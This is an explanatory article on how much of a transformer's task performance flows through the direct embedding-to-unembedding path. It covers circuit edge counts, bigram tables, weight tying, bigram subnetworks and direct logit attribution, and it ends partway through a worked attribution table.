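# How much of a transformer's task performance comes through the direct path from embedding to unembedding

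## The residual stream, the direct path and the edges of a circuit

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, predicts the next piece of a text by sending a vector for each piece so far through a stack of processing blocks. Each block adds its result to the vector. The original vector, which encodes little more than the identity of the current piece of text, is therefore still part of the final sum and affects the prediction. This route from input to output, which bypasses every block, is the direct path. How much of the signal behind a right answer takes this path is a question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. It matters because researchers often find that a handful of connections carry most of what a task needs, and this result can change depending on whether the direct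 path counts as one of those connections.

### From token to prediction

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, in a learned table. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the test case for much of this research, then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Most newer models add position information only inside the attention blocks, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods. In those models, the embedding represents only the token.

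The vector then passes through the layers, of which GPT-2 small has twelve. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block has several heads that run in parallel. A head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of the vectors there, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the vector at the current position. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original vector.

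Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Blocks read from it and write to it, and whatever a block writes stays there unless a later block cancels it. Since everything enters by addition, the stream after the last layer has a simple form:

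$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding (including the position vector, in GPT-2's case), $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. The model normalises this vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

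Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up afterwards. So, with the normalisation left aside, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum with one term per component:

$$\text{logits} = x_0 W_U + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} W_U + \sum_{l} m_l W_U$$

The first term is the direct path.

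Leaving out the normalisation is harmless when explaining the direct path, but less so when measuring its contribution. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can treat normalisation as a fixed linear step only while holding the standard deviation constant. The standard deviation is computed from the whole final residual stream, so every block's output affects how much the embedding's term is scaled, even though the blocks don't change the term itself.

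The direct path can supply only a bigram prediction, a guess at the next token from the current token alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied a task that needs more than this, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a store, and the text ends partway through saying that Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone. The right continuation is "John". The model makes this prediction at the last position, where the token is "to", so the amounts the direct path adds to the logits of "John" and "Mary" depend only on "to" (and, in GPT-2, on its position). Swapping the two names throughout the prompt makes "Mary" the right answer but leaves those amounts unchanged.

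The plain sum does not describe every current model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, that have several parallel residual streams instead of one. At each layer, a small matrix mixes the streams as the block's output is added, and the model computes that matrix anew for each input. Calculating the embedding's share of the final state therefore requires the product of all the mixing matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of such multi-stream models, warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

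### From the sum to a graph

Like the output, each block's input is a sum of the embedding and whatever the earlier blocks wrote, so each term can be treated as a separate input with its own connection. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the software does not compute these connections separately. Additivity justifies drawing them, even between layers that are far apart. The nodes of the resulting graph are the embedding, the heads, the MLP blocks and the output. An edge connects one component's output to the input of a later component through the residual stream.

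The direct edge runs from the embedding to the unembedding and represents the direct path in the graph. An input edge runs from the embedding to a head or MLP block, an output edge from a head or MLP block to the unembedding, and an intermediate edge from one head or MLP block to a later one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number that end at the output is easy to check. Each of the 12 layers has 12 heads and one MLP block, which makes 156 components, and the embedding makes 157. The output reads from all of them, so 157 edges end there, and exactly one of the 157 is the direct edge. The rest of the total is large because a head reads the stream in three places, once each for its queries, keys and values (the first two set the attention weights, the third supplies the content that the head moves). Every connection into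 a head therefore counts as three edges. Sorting Li and Janson's total by kind gives this:

| Kind of edge | From | To | Number | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | embedding | unembedding | 1 | 0.003% |
| Output | head or MLP block | unembedding | 156 | 0.5% |
| Input | embedding | head or MLP block | 444 | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | head or MLP block | later head or MLP block | 31,890 | 98.2% |

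(Anyone checking the source should know that Li and Janson give 156 as the number of nodes. That figure leaves out the embedding and the output, although their edge counts include both.)

The total number of edges depends on the convention used, and it varies widely between studies of the same model. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, uses 2,041 edges for GPT-2, which is the number you get if each layer's attention block has a single input instead of three for every head. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes a separate copy of every node for each token position and gets roughly 590,000 edges on IOI prompts. The direct path into the prediction at a given position counts as one edge under all of these conventions, but the number of other edges changes. The top 1% of edges is about 325 edges in Li and Janson's graph and about 20 in Senthil Kumar's.

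The graph's edges also depend on the model's architecture. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the open Pythia models, in which the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel on the same input. A head in these models therefore has no edge to the MLP block of its own layer. GPT-2 small has 144 such edges.

### Two terms that cause confusion

Papers often report on skip edges, which pass over at least one layer. This category overlaps with the four kinds above. Bayat Makou and colleagues state that their edge categories overlap, and by their definitions the direct edge is an input edge, an output edge and a skip edge. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the direct edge from a figure for all skip edges, since it is one of many thousands in the group.

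A count of skip edges also needs a baseline. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of distinct layers, and 55 of them are at least two layers apart, so five in six of all possible head-to-head edges are skip edges. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) provides a baseline. It uses a statistical test to select 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges between heads. The median distance between writer and reader is five layers for the selected edges, compared with four for all eligible pairs. The selected edges do lean towards long range, but less than a count of skip edges alone would suggest.

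The phrase "direct path" can also mislead. Elhage et al. and Ferrando et al. use it for the embedding's own route to the unembedding, but work on particular tasks often uses it differently. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses it for the path from a head or an MLP block to the logits, and *Interpretability in the Wild* calls the corresponding quantity a head's direct effect on the logits. Both describe output edges, whose signal has already passed through at least one block, and often many. A large direct effect in this sense is therefore no evidence that the embedding's own route matters. Calling these paths "output edges" is safer and leaves "direct path" for the embedding's route.

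### Ablation, circuits, faithfulness and concentration

Researchers test whether an edge matters by ablating it. They replace the signal on that edge with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt, and measure how much worse the model does. The choice of replacement can change the result. Ablating an edge is more targeted than ablating a component. If researchers ablate the edge from the embedding to the unembedding, every head and MLP block still receives the embedding.

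A circuit is a small part of a model's computational graph that is enough to do a task. Conmy and colleagues built a search procedure, ACDC, that works backwards from the output and drops every edge whose ablation changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. They tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the correct continuation is a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

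Faithfulness is how much of the full model's task score remains when all edges outside the circuit are ablated. The score can be accuracy, or a logit difference such as the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Some authors instead measure how much the circuit's whole output distribution differs from the model's.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges in the circuit, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. They found that source-level evaluation inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also keeps the direct edge whenever the circuit includes any edge from the embedding, so a faithfulness figure from a source-level test can't show whether the task needed the direct path.

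Concentration is the share of the total measured importance that the few highest-scoring edges hold. If edge $e$ has score $s_e$, the concentration in the top $k$ edges is

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{e \in \text{top } k} |s_e|}{\sum_{e} |s_e|}$$

High concentration does not guarantee faithfulness, because the scores usually describe edges one at a time, and individually important edges need not form a working circuit. For a task of copying a token from earlier in the text, Bayat Makou and colleagues selected the top edges by EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients. In the four larger Pythia models, these sets reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges reached 79–99%.

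### Why the direct edge is unusual

The direct edge is the only edge that connects the input to the output by itself. Every other edge is part of longer routes. Ablating an edge can change the signal on output or intermediate edges downstream, and cutting an input edge changes what a block receives. Cutting other edges doesn't change the signal on the direct edge, which comes straight from the embedding, and cutting the direct edge doesn't change any block's input. The direct edge therefore interacts with the rest of the model only through the final normalisation, which makes its effect unusually easy to measure in isolation.

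The direct edge is also the only edge into the output that can never carry information from another position. An output edge from a head can carry a name from twenty tokens back. On IOI, the direct edge carries only the token "to", so if each name is right equally often across the prompts, any push it gives towards one name helps on half of them and hurts on the other half.

Yet the direct edge's score can be large. The graph splits each attention block into twelve heads with three inputs each, while the direct edge carries the entire embedding to the logits. On ordinary text, the current token alone often narrows down the next one, so this edge may well outrank nearly all of the other 32,490. If it does, it raises $C_k$ for every $k$, and part of what looks like a sparse circuit is a table lookup that involves no attention or MLP block.

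## Bigram predictions from the direct path and from the first MLP

The lookup table behind the direct path has one entry for every ordered pair of tokens. The entry for "Barack" and "Obama" is the amount that a current token "Barack" adds to the logit of "Obama". Elhage and colleagues study this table by stripping a transformer of everything else. Their zero-layer transformer has no attention or MLP blocks. It embeds the current token and unembeds it straight away, so the direct path is the whole model:

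$$T = W_U W_E$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, which reverses the order of the factors compared with $x_0 W_U$ above but changes none of the numbers.) If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $u_j$ is the vector that the unembedding matrix holds for token $j$, the entry for $j$ following $i$ is a dot product:

$$s(i \to j) = u_j \cdot e_i$$

### The best table for a model with no blocks

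Training lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Let $p(i)$ be the share of positions in the training text where the current token is $i$, and $p(j \mid i)$ the share of those where $j$ comes next. The loss of the zero-layer model is then

$$L = -\sum_i p(i) \sum_j p(j \mid i)\,\log q(j \mid i), \qquad q(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp s(i\to j)}{\sum_k \exp s(i\to k)}$$

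For each current token, the inner sum is smallest when $q(j \mid i) = p(j \mid i)$ for every $j$. Any other prediction adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is positive. Taking logarithms gives the best scores:

$$s(i \to j) = \log p(j \mid i) + c_i$$

The constant $c_i$ can be anything, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. So the ideal table holds the bigram log-likelihoods.

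In a small example, the vocabulary has three words and the text has 100 pairs of neighbouring words. Each cell below gives the pair's count and, in brackets, the best score with $c_i = 0$.

| Current word | Next: "Barack" | Next: "Obama" | Next: "said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | 1 (−3.40) | 27 (−0.11) | 2 (−2.71) |
| "Obama" | 1 (−3.40) | 1 (−3.40) | 28 (−0.07) |
| "said" | 28 (−0.36) | 2 (−3.00) | 10 (−1.39) |

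"Obama" follows "Barack" 27 of the 30 times that "Barack" is the current word, so its probability is 0.9, and the logarithm of that is −0.11. With these scores the model has a loss of 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that used only the frequency of each word would have a loss of 1.09 nats.

### What limits the table

No choice of weights can bring the loss in this example below 0.50, because the table's predictions depend only on the current token. After "said", the table gives "Barack" a probability of 0.7 regardless of the earlier tokens.

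With a realistic vocabulary, unlike the three-word one, the table's entries can't all vary independently. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens, so its table has about 2.5 billion entries, but each entry is a dot product of vectors with only 768 dimensions, which limits the table's rank to at most 768. A model that gets important entries right will therefore get some others wrong. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports a clear case in a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. In the row for the token "IN", the largest entry was for "utions", a fragment that never follows "IN" in the training text. This entry does harm whenever it affects the output, but it does little harm in practice because the other paths usually lower the score for "utions" enough that the entry doesn't matter.

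Many models also tie the two matrices, which means that they use the same vector for a token as input and as output. Then $u_j = e_j$, and the table is symmetric:

$$s(i \to j) = e_j \cdot e_i = s(j \to i)$$

When the embedding and unembedding are tied, the direct path gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Neel Nanda objects to tying for this reason in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, and gives the example of "The", which often follows a full stop but is rarely followed by one. The two next-word probabilities can still differ, because softmax normalizes each score against the others in its row, and those may be higher in one row than in the other. But in text generated from a symmetric table of scores, every pair of words would appear as often as its reversal.

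In the example, the best symmetric table replaces each count with the average of that count and the count for the reversed pair, so "Barack Obama" and "Obama Barack" both get 14. The model now predicts "Obama" after "Barack" and "Barack" after "Obama" with the same probability, 0.47. The loss rises from 0.50 to 0.92, which loses most of the improvement over using word frequencies alone.

A tied table can't reach even that. A token's score for following itself is $e_i \cdot e_i$, the squared length of its embedding. Because $|e_i - e_j|^2$ is never negative, the score for any pair is at most the average of the two tokens' self-scores. If "Obama" scores highly after "Barack", at least one of the two words scores at least as highly after itself. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, points out that the direct path of a tied model therefore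 tends to predict a repeat of the current token. It suggests that some heads may form partly because they cancel this tendency, but adds that similar heads exist in untied models, where this can't be the reason. In GPT-2 the symmetry is approximate because the final normalisation comes between the two matrices.

According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, while Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models don't. Findings about the direct path in GPT-2 may therefore not hold for most large models.

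Lopardo and colleagues also compared each token's input vector with its output vector in untied models. The average cosine similarity was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the two vectors are close to perpendicular. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports the same pattern in several untied models. The direct path can still contribute to predictions in such models, because the comparison covers only the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's score for following itself. Words seldom repeat immediately, so bigram predictions depend mainly on the entries off the diagonal.

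### What a full model leaves to the direct path

In a full model the direct path shares the work with every block. Suppose that the blocks add $b_j(c)$ to the logit of token $j$ in context $c$. With the normalisation left aside, the model's score for $j$ is $s(i \to j) + b_j(c)$, and the slope of the loss with respect to one table entry is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(i \to j)} = p(i)\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[q(j \mid c)\,\big|\,\text{current token } i\big] - p(j \mid i)\Big)$$

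The slope is zero when the model's average probability for $j$ over all contexts ending in $i$ equals the bigram frequency. Training therefore pushes the table towards correcting the blocks' average errors and does not require it to hold the full log-likelihoods.

In the example, the correct log-odds of "Obama" over "said" after "Barack" are $\ln(27/2) = 2.60$. If an MLP block supplies 2.0, the table needs to supply only 0.6. If the block supplies 3.0, the table should contribute $-0.4$, which favors "said", even though "Obama" is by far the most common continuation. A low or negative table entry therefore does not show that the model has failed to learn the bigram.

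Elhage and colleagues say that the direct path in larger models holds a kind of "residual" of the bigram statistics. They found that it often represents pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Barack" and "Obama". But the loss depends only on the sum of the paths' outputs. If an entry in the direct path's table went up by 1 and a block's output for the same pair of tokens went down by 1, every prediction would stay the same. Theory therefore doesn't settle how a trained model divides its bigram knowledge between the paths, so this has to be measured.

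### Reading the table from a trained model

The table can be computed from the weights alone, in four steps.

1. Fold the final normalisation into the matrices. Multiply each dimension of the unembedding by the learned gain for that dimension, and subtract from each embedding the mean of its entries. (Models with RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation, need no subtraction.) Leave out the learned shift, which adds the same logits whatever the current token is. The division by the standard deviation stays outside the table. It changes the size of the scores in a row but not their order.
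2. Centre the logits by subtracting the mean of each row. It also helps to subtract the mean of each column, because otherwise common words such as "the" may top every row. A score then measures how far the current token raises a continuation above its usual level.
3. List the top continuations for a sample of frequent tokens. In a tied model, set the diagonal aside.
4. Count how often the listed pairs occur in the training text or a similar corpus, and score the table as a whole against those counts.

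For the last step, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines a suitable measure, the bigram score. It is the cross-entropy between the corpus's bigram distribution $\tilde q$ and the model's prediction, averaged over 5,000 fixed positions:

$$B = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} \tilde q(j \mid t_i)\,\log p(j \mid t_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the current token at position $i$. The measure's lowest possible value is the entropy of the bigram distribution, which is 0.50 in the three-word example. The measure was designed for a complete model's predictions, but it works equally well for the softmax of the table's rows. The standard deviation does matter here, because larger scores make a more confident prediction. A sensible choice for the standard deviation is its typical value in ordinary runs of the full model.

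The case of "utions" shows why a list of top continuations is not enough. Turner and colleagues rank weights instead by how much they affect the output. For a single table entry, their measure comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\text{current token is } i)\; s(i\to j)^2\; q_j\,(1-q_j)\big]$$

where $q_j$ is the full model's probability for $j$. An entry scores low if the full model never considers $j$ likely after $i$, however large the entry is. By this measure "utions" came out about a thousand times lower than the strongest continuations of "IN". The new top two were "T" and "E", both of which do follow "IN" in capitalised text.

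Their worked example, the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", also shows that a path's highest-scoring token may be a poor guide to the model's prediction. After "IN", the direct path (with the position vector included) scored "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model still predicted the correct "E", because all three paths scored it fairly high.

### Bigram tables from larger models

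Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extract bigram tables from models of up to 7 billion parameters, again without running them on any text. They include paths through MLP blocks, which are nonlinear, so multiplying matrices is no longer enough. Their tool is the jet, a Taylor expansion cut off after a chosen number of terms and treated as a function. In the simplest case, it replaces a block's response to a sum with a weighted sum of its responses to each part:

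$$f(a+b) = w_1 f(a) + w_2 f(b) + \text{remainder}$$

Doing this at every block splits a model with $L$ blocks into $2^L$ paths from input to output, plus a remainder. The output of a path that avoids all attention blocks depends only on the current token. Chen and colleagues feed every token in the vocabulary through such paths to get what they call jet bigrams.

The simplest of these paths goes from the embedding through the final normalisation to the unembedding. This is the direct path on its own, except that the normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the embedding instead of that of the whole residual stream. This difference only rescales each row of scores. Other paths also pass through one MLP block.

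Chen and colleagues tracked the jet bigrams of OLMo-7B through 555,000 training steps. The top pairs were nonsense at first ("ICUirling") and gradually gave way to real phrases such as "at least". The top ten settled at around step 200,000. The loss had almost stopped falling by step 50,000, but the model kept acquiring the top 1,000 pairs of its final state at a steady rate long after that. Some pairs took much longer than others. The score for "at least" rose sharply early in training and then fell, perhaps because the training data had included many other continuations of "at", while the score for "make sure" was still rising at the end.

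After Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on code, the token pairs that had gained most included programming terms such as "getters" and "Assertion". After it was fine-tuned for chat, the total probability of a set of toxic pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377, while the model's score on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic text, dropped from 21.25 to 0. Fine-tuning can evidently change a model's behaviour in context a great deal while leaving its current-token tables almost the same.

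It is unclear how much of this comes from the direct path, because the case studies use both the pure path from embedding to unembedding and paths through up to one MLP block. The results therefore describe what the models can predict without attention. The MLP paths do contribute. In OLMo-7B, the path through one early MLP block promotes the ending "-ing", and in Llama-2-7B two different blocks do. When Chen and colleagues ablated such blocks, the logits of the endings fell in every case.

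The remainder is a more basic problem. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and it receives 1 from the embedding and −1 from an attention head. Its total input is 0, so it outputs 0. Given the embedding alone, it would output 1, so the path from the embedding appears to contribute something that never happens in the actual model. Chen and colleagues state that the remainder need not shrink as terms are added to the expansion, and that a model has many valid expansions, depending on the chosen parts and weights. A jet bigram therefore describes what a path would do by itself and can't be read as a share of the model's logits. This problem affects the direct path less than the others, because its only nonlinear step is the final normalisation.

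### Subnetworks that predict bigrams

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, approach the matter from the other side and look for the smallest part of a model that can predict bigrams. They worked with Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters and GPT-2 models of up to 774 million. They froze each model's weights and learned a mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for every weight, by minimising

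$$\text{CrossEntropy}(P, \text{masked model}) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|}$$

$P$ is the bigram distribution and $M$ is the mask. The second term is the average mask value, so a larger $\lambda$ favours a smaller subnetwork. The mask was gradually sharpened during training until nearly every value was close to 0 or 1. The weights with a mask value of 1 form the subnetwork, and all other masked weights are set to zero.

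The mask does not cover the embedding, the unembedding or the normalisation parameters. These always stay on, so every subnetwork contains the complete direct path.

Chang and Bergen compared the subnetworks' surprisals with those of true bigram predictions. A token's surprisal is $-\log$ of its predicted probability. In each of the eight models, they found a subnetwork whose surprisals had a correlation above 0.95 with the bigram surprisals. The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million active parameters, regardless of model size, and much smaller subnetworks came close. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters covered by the mask reached a correlation of 0.959.

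At every stage of training, the first MLP block contains more of these parameters than any other block. The subnetworks spread out somewhat later in training. By the end, attention blocks contain 17.9% of the subnetwork in Pythia 1B, mostly in the matrices that determine what a head moves rather than where it attends.

The first layer also accounts for a large part of the residual stream's rotation from the current token towards the next one. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors back to the embeddings and forward to the final vectors, then computed the median angle by which each map rotates the space. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the angle to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the angle to the final vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this rotation, while random subnetworks of the same size and layout did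 so much less.

The most informative results on the direct path come from a control experiment in the paper's appendix. Chang and Bergen emptied the subnetwork, leaving only the embedding, the normalisation and the unembedding. In another version, they put a learned linear map between the embedding and the unembedding. The table gives the correlation with bigram surprisals for subnetworks with no penalty on size.

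| Model | Full model | Direct path alone | Direct path with a learned linear map | Bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.987 |

The direct path alone is a poor bigram predictor in all three models. It accounts for 9%, 39% and 46% of the variance in bigram surprisal (the squared correlations), compared with 93–97% for the subnetworks. Even these figures may overstate how well it predicts bigrams. Common tokens have low surprisal under almost any reasonable predictor, so a table of word frequencies alone would also show a positive correlation. The full models have similar correlations, but in their case the reason is that they use context and so depart from bigram predictions.

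The column with the linear map helps explain why the direct path is weak. The embeddings contain most of the information needed for bigram prediction, but they are not aligned with the unembedding. In Pythia 1B, adding one matrix raises the correlation from 0.628 to 0.936. The first layer does much of this alignment. The rank limit doesn't explain the weakness, because the correlation rises even though the added matrix cannot raise the table's rank above the model's width. The first MLP block has the same limit, since its output goes through the same unembedding. Tying doesn't explain the weakness in Pythia either, because Pythia doesn't tie its embedding and unembedding.

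Finding a subnetwork does not prove that the model relies on it. Chang and Bergen also ran their search on models with random weights and still got correlations of 0.76–0.90, or 0.97–0.99 with the trained embedding and unembedding. A mask over millions of weights can evidently produce bigram predictions even when those weights were never trained to make them. They therefore also ran an ablation. Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork optimised to preserve the model's own predictions, and the model's text collapsed into repetitions of one frequent token. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect.

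This is strong evidence that the subnetwork's weights matter to the model, but it doesn't show that the full model computes a bigram prediction in its first layer and then refines it. Chang and Bergen explicitly avoid claiming that it does. Unembedding the early layers directly would miss many bigram predictions, and a learned linear map would find too many, because it can produce good ones even from the raw embeddings.

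### The effective embedding

Work on GPT-2 small had already led to a similar view of the first MLP block. McDougall and colleagues note that in several known circuits, where a later component needs to know the identity of a token, the output of the first MLP block is often more important than the embedding. They therefore define the token's effective embedding as the output of this block when the first attention block is ablated:

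$$e_i^{\text{eff}} = \text{MLP}_0(e_i)$$

With attention ablated, the effective embedding depends only on the token, as the embedding does. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so the ablation would be unnecessary.

McDougall and colleagues use the effective embedding to explain a head in the eleventh layer that lowers the logits of words already present in the text. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head receives a token's effective embedding as input, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. The effective embedding only partly accounts for the head's attention. When they kept only its direction in the vectors that determine where the head attends, attention to important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median drop was 0.06 with a fuller version, which they obtained by running the model with attention restricted to the current token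 and the marker at the start of the text. This version also includes what other early blocks compute from the token.

To justify the definition, they deleted the embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP block had added its output. The average loss on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The deletion cuts the embedding's edges to all later layers as well as its direct edge to the unembedding, so the change in loss doesn't isolate the effect of the direct path, and gains and losses on different edges could partly cancel. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-2 small depends on its direct path for bigram prediction in general.

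### Telling the two sources apart

A model that predicts "Obama" after "Barack" in every context is making a bigram prediction. That prediction may come from the direct path, from the first MLP block or from several blocks together. All of these can compute a function of the current token alone, so good bigram predictions are not evidence of a strong direct path.

A test that separates them can borrow the restricted attention of McDougall and colleagues. If each position attends only to itself and the start marker, the whole model becomes a function of the current token (and, in GPT-2, its position). One then computes the bigram score for three versions of the final sum:

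| Version | Embedding in the final sum | Block outputs in the final sum |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | yes | yes |
| Direct path alone | yes | no |
| Blocks alone | no | yes |

In the "blocks alone" version, the final sum leaves out the embedding, but every block still receives it as input. The final normalisation should use the intact version's standard deviation in every version, because otherwise removing one part would rescale the other. It also helps to check first that the intact version predicts bigrams well, since the blocks may behave oddly with so little to attend to.

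If the blocks alone score nearly as well as the full model and the direct path alone scores badly, the blocks produce the bigram predictions. If the reverse is true, the direct path does. If each scores well alone, they duplicate each other. Both may also score badly alone. In a tied model, for instance, the blocks might use part of their output to cancel the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token, and would then overcorrect without it. In that case, the predictions can't be credited to either part alone.

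The three-word example shows how large an effect to expect when the parts add up. The direct path contributes 0.6 and an MLP block contributes 2.0. After "Barack", the direct path alone makes "Obama" 1.8 times as likely as "said", the block alone makes it 7.4 times as likely, and together they give the correct ratio of 13.5.

Chang and Bergen's control supplies a version of the middle row, and its low correlations count against the direct path. Their work doesn't supply the last row, because all of their subnetworks include the direct path. The deletion by McDougall and colleagues comes close to it for GPT-2 small, but they measured the overall loss and not the fit to bigram counts. A figure from one model is also a poor guide to other models, even in the same family. The direct path alone has a correlation of 0.305 in Pythia 160M and 0.628 in Pythia 1B, though neither model ties its embeddings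 and both were trained on the same data.

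## Scoring the embedding's direct contribution to an answer

How well the direct path predicts bigrams in general is a poor guide to its role in any one task. On a task, the quantity of interest is how far the embedding raises the right answer above a wrong one. Direct logit attribution measures this by splitting the logit difference into one term for each component that wrote to the final residual stream. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the formal statement for models with RMSNorm:

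$$\text{logit}(y)-\text{logit}(y') = \frac{w\cdot x_0+\sum_{l,h} w\cdot a_{l,h}+\sum_l w\cdot m_l}{\rho}, \qquad w=\gamma\odot(u_y-u_{y'})$$

Here $y$ is the right answer and $y'$ the wrong one, $\gamma$ is the learned gain of the final normalisation (one number per dimension), and $\rho$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x_{\text{final}}$. The term with $x_0$ is the direct path's contribution.

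### The calculation

1. Choose the answer pair. Both answers should be single tokens that the model could plausibly produce at that point.
2. Form the readout direction $w$. Subtract the wrong answer's unembedding vector from the right answer's, and multiply each dimension by its gain.
3. Take the dot product of $w$ with the embedding of the last token, and with the output of every head and MLP block at that position.
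4. Divide each result by $\rho$, measured on the same prompt.

Taking the difference between two answers' logits removes offsets that don't affect the prediction. A component that raises all logits by 3 contributes 3 to the right answer's logit but 0 to the logit difference.

Computing the embedding's dot product doesn't require running the model, because the product is the difference between two entries in the last token's row of the direct path's table. For a given last token and answer pair, it is the same on every prompt, and only $\rho$ varies. Where each answer is right equally often, as with the names in IOI, positive and negative contributions cancel in the average, so anyone who averages over prompts should also report the average magnitude.

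In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, $\rho$ is the standard deviation, and each component's output must be centred in the same way as the embeddings in the direct path's table. The position vector and the learned shift each have a separate term. In models that apply a nonlinear cap after the unembedding, the terms add up to the score before the cap, not the final logit. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, excluded two Gemma-4 models from a comparison of logit decompositions because of this cap.

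Comparing the sum of all terms with the model's own logit difference is a useful check. Gao and Gao found an average error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B.

In Gao and Gao's sentence-labelling task, each prompt contains twelve example sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", then a new sentence and an arrow. In Qwen3-4B, the right label led the wrong one by 0.68 nats on average. Attention heads in layers 30–35 contributed +0.66, heads in layers 21–29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLP blocks contributed −0.11. Gao and Gao give no separate figure for the embedding, but these three groups add up to 0.69, which leaves −0.01 for the embedding, the heads in the first 21 layers and the earlier MLP blocks together. This remainder is smaller than the reconstruction error, and the terms in it may cancel, so it doesn't show that the embedding's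 term is small.

Their other measurement is more informative. When they replaced the new sentence with one from the other class, the original answer lost 1.33 nats. The last token was still an arrow, so the embedding's dot product was identical and the embedding could contribute to this change only through $\rho$.

### Net and absolute shares

Suppose that the dot products on one prompt are 1.2 for the embedding, 9.0 for all heads and −2.2 for all MLP blocks, and that $\rho$ is 4. The logit difference is then $8.0/4 = 2.0$.

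| Component | Dot product | Contribution to logit difference | Net share | Absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.2 | 0.30 | 15% | 10% |
| Heads | 9.0 | 2.25 | 112.5% | 73% |
| MLP blocks | −2.2 | −0.55 | −27.5% | 18% |
| Total | 8.0 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |

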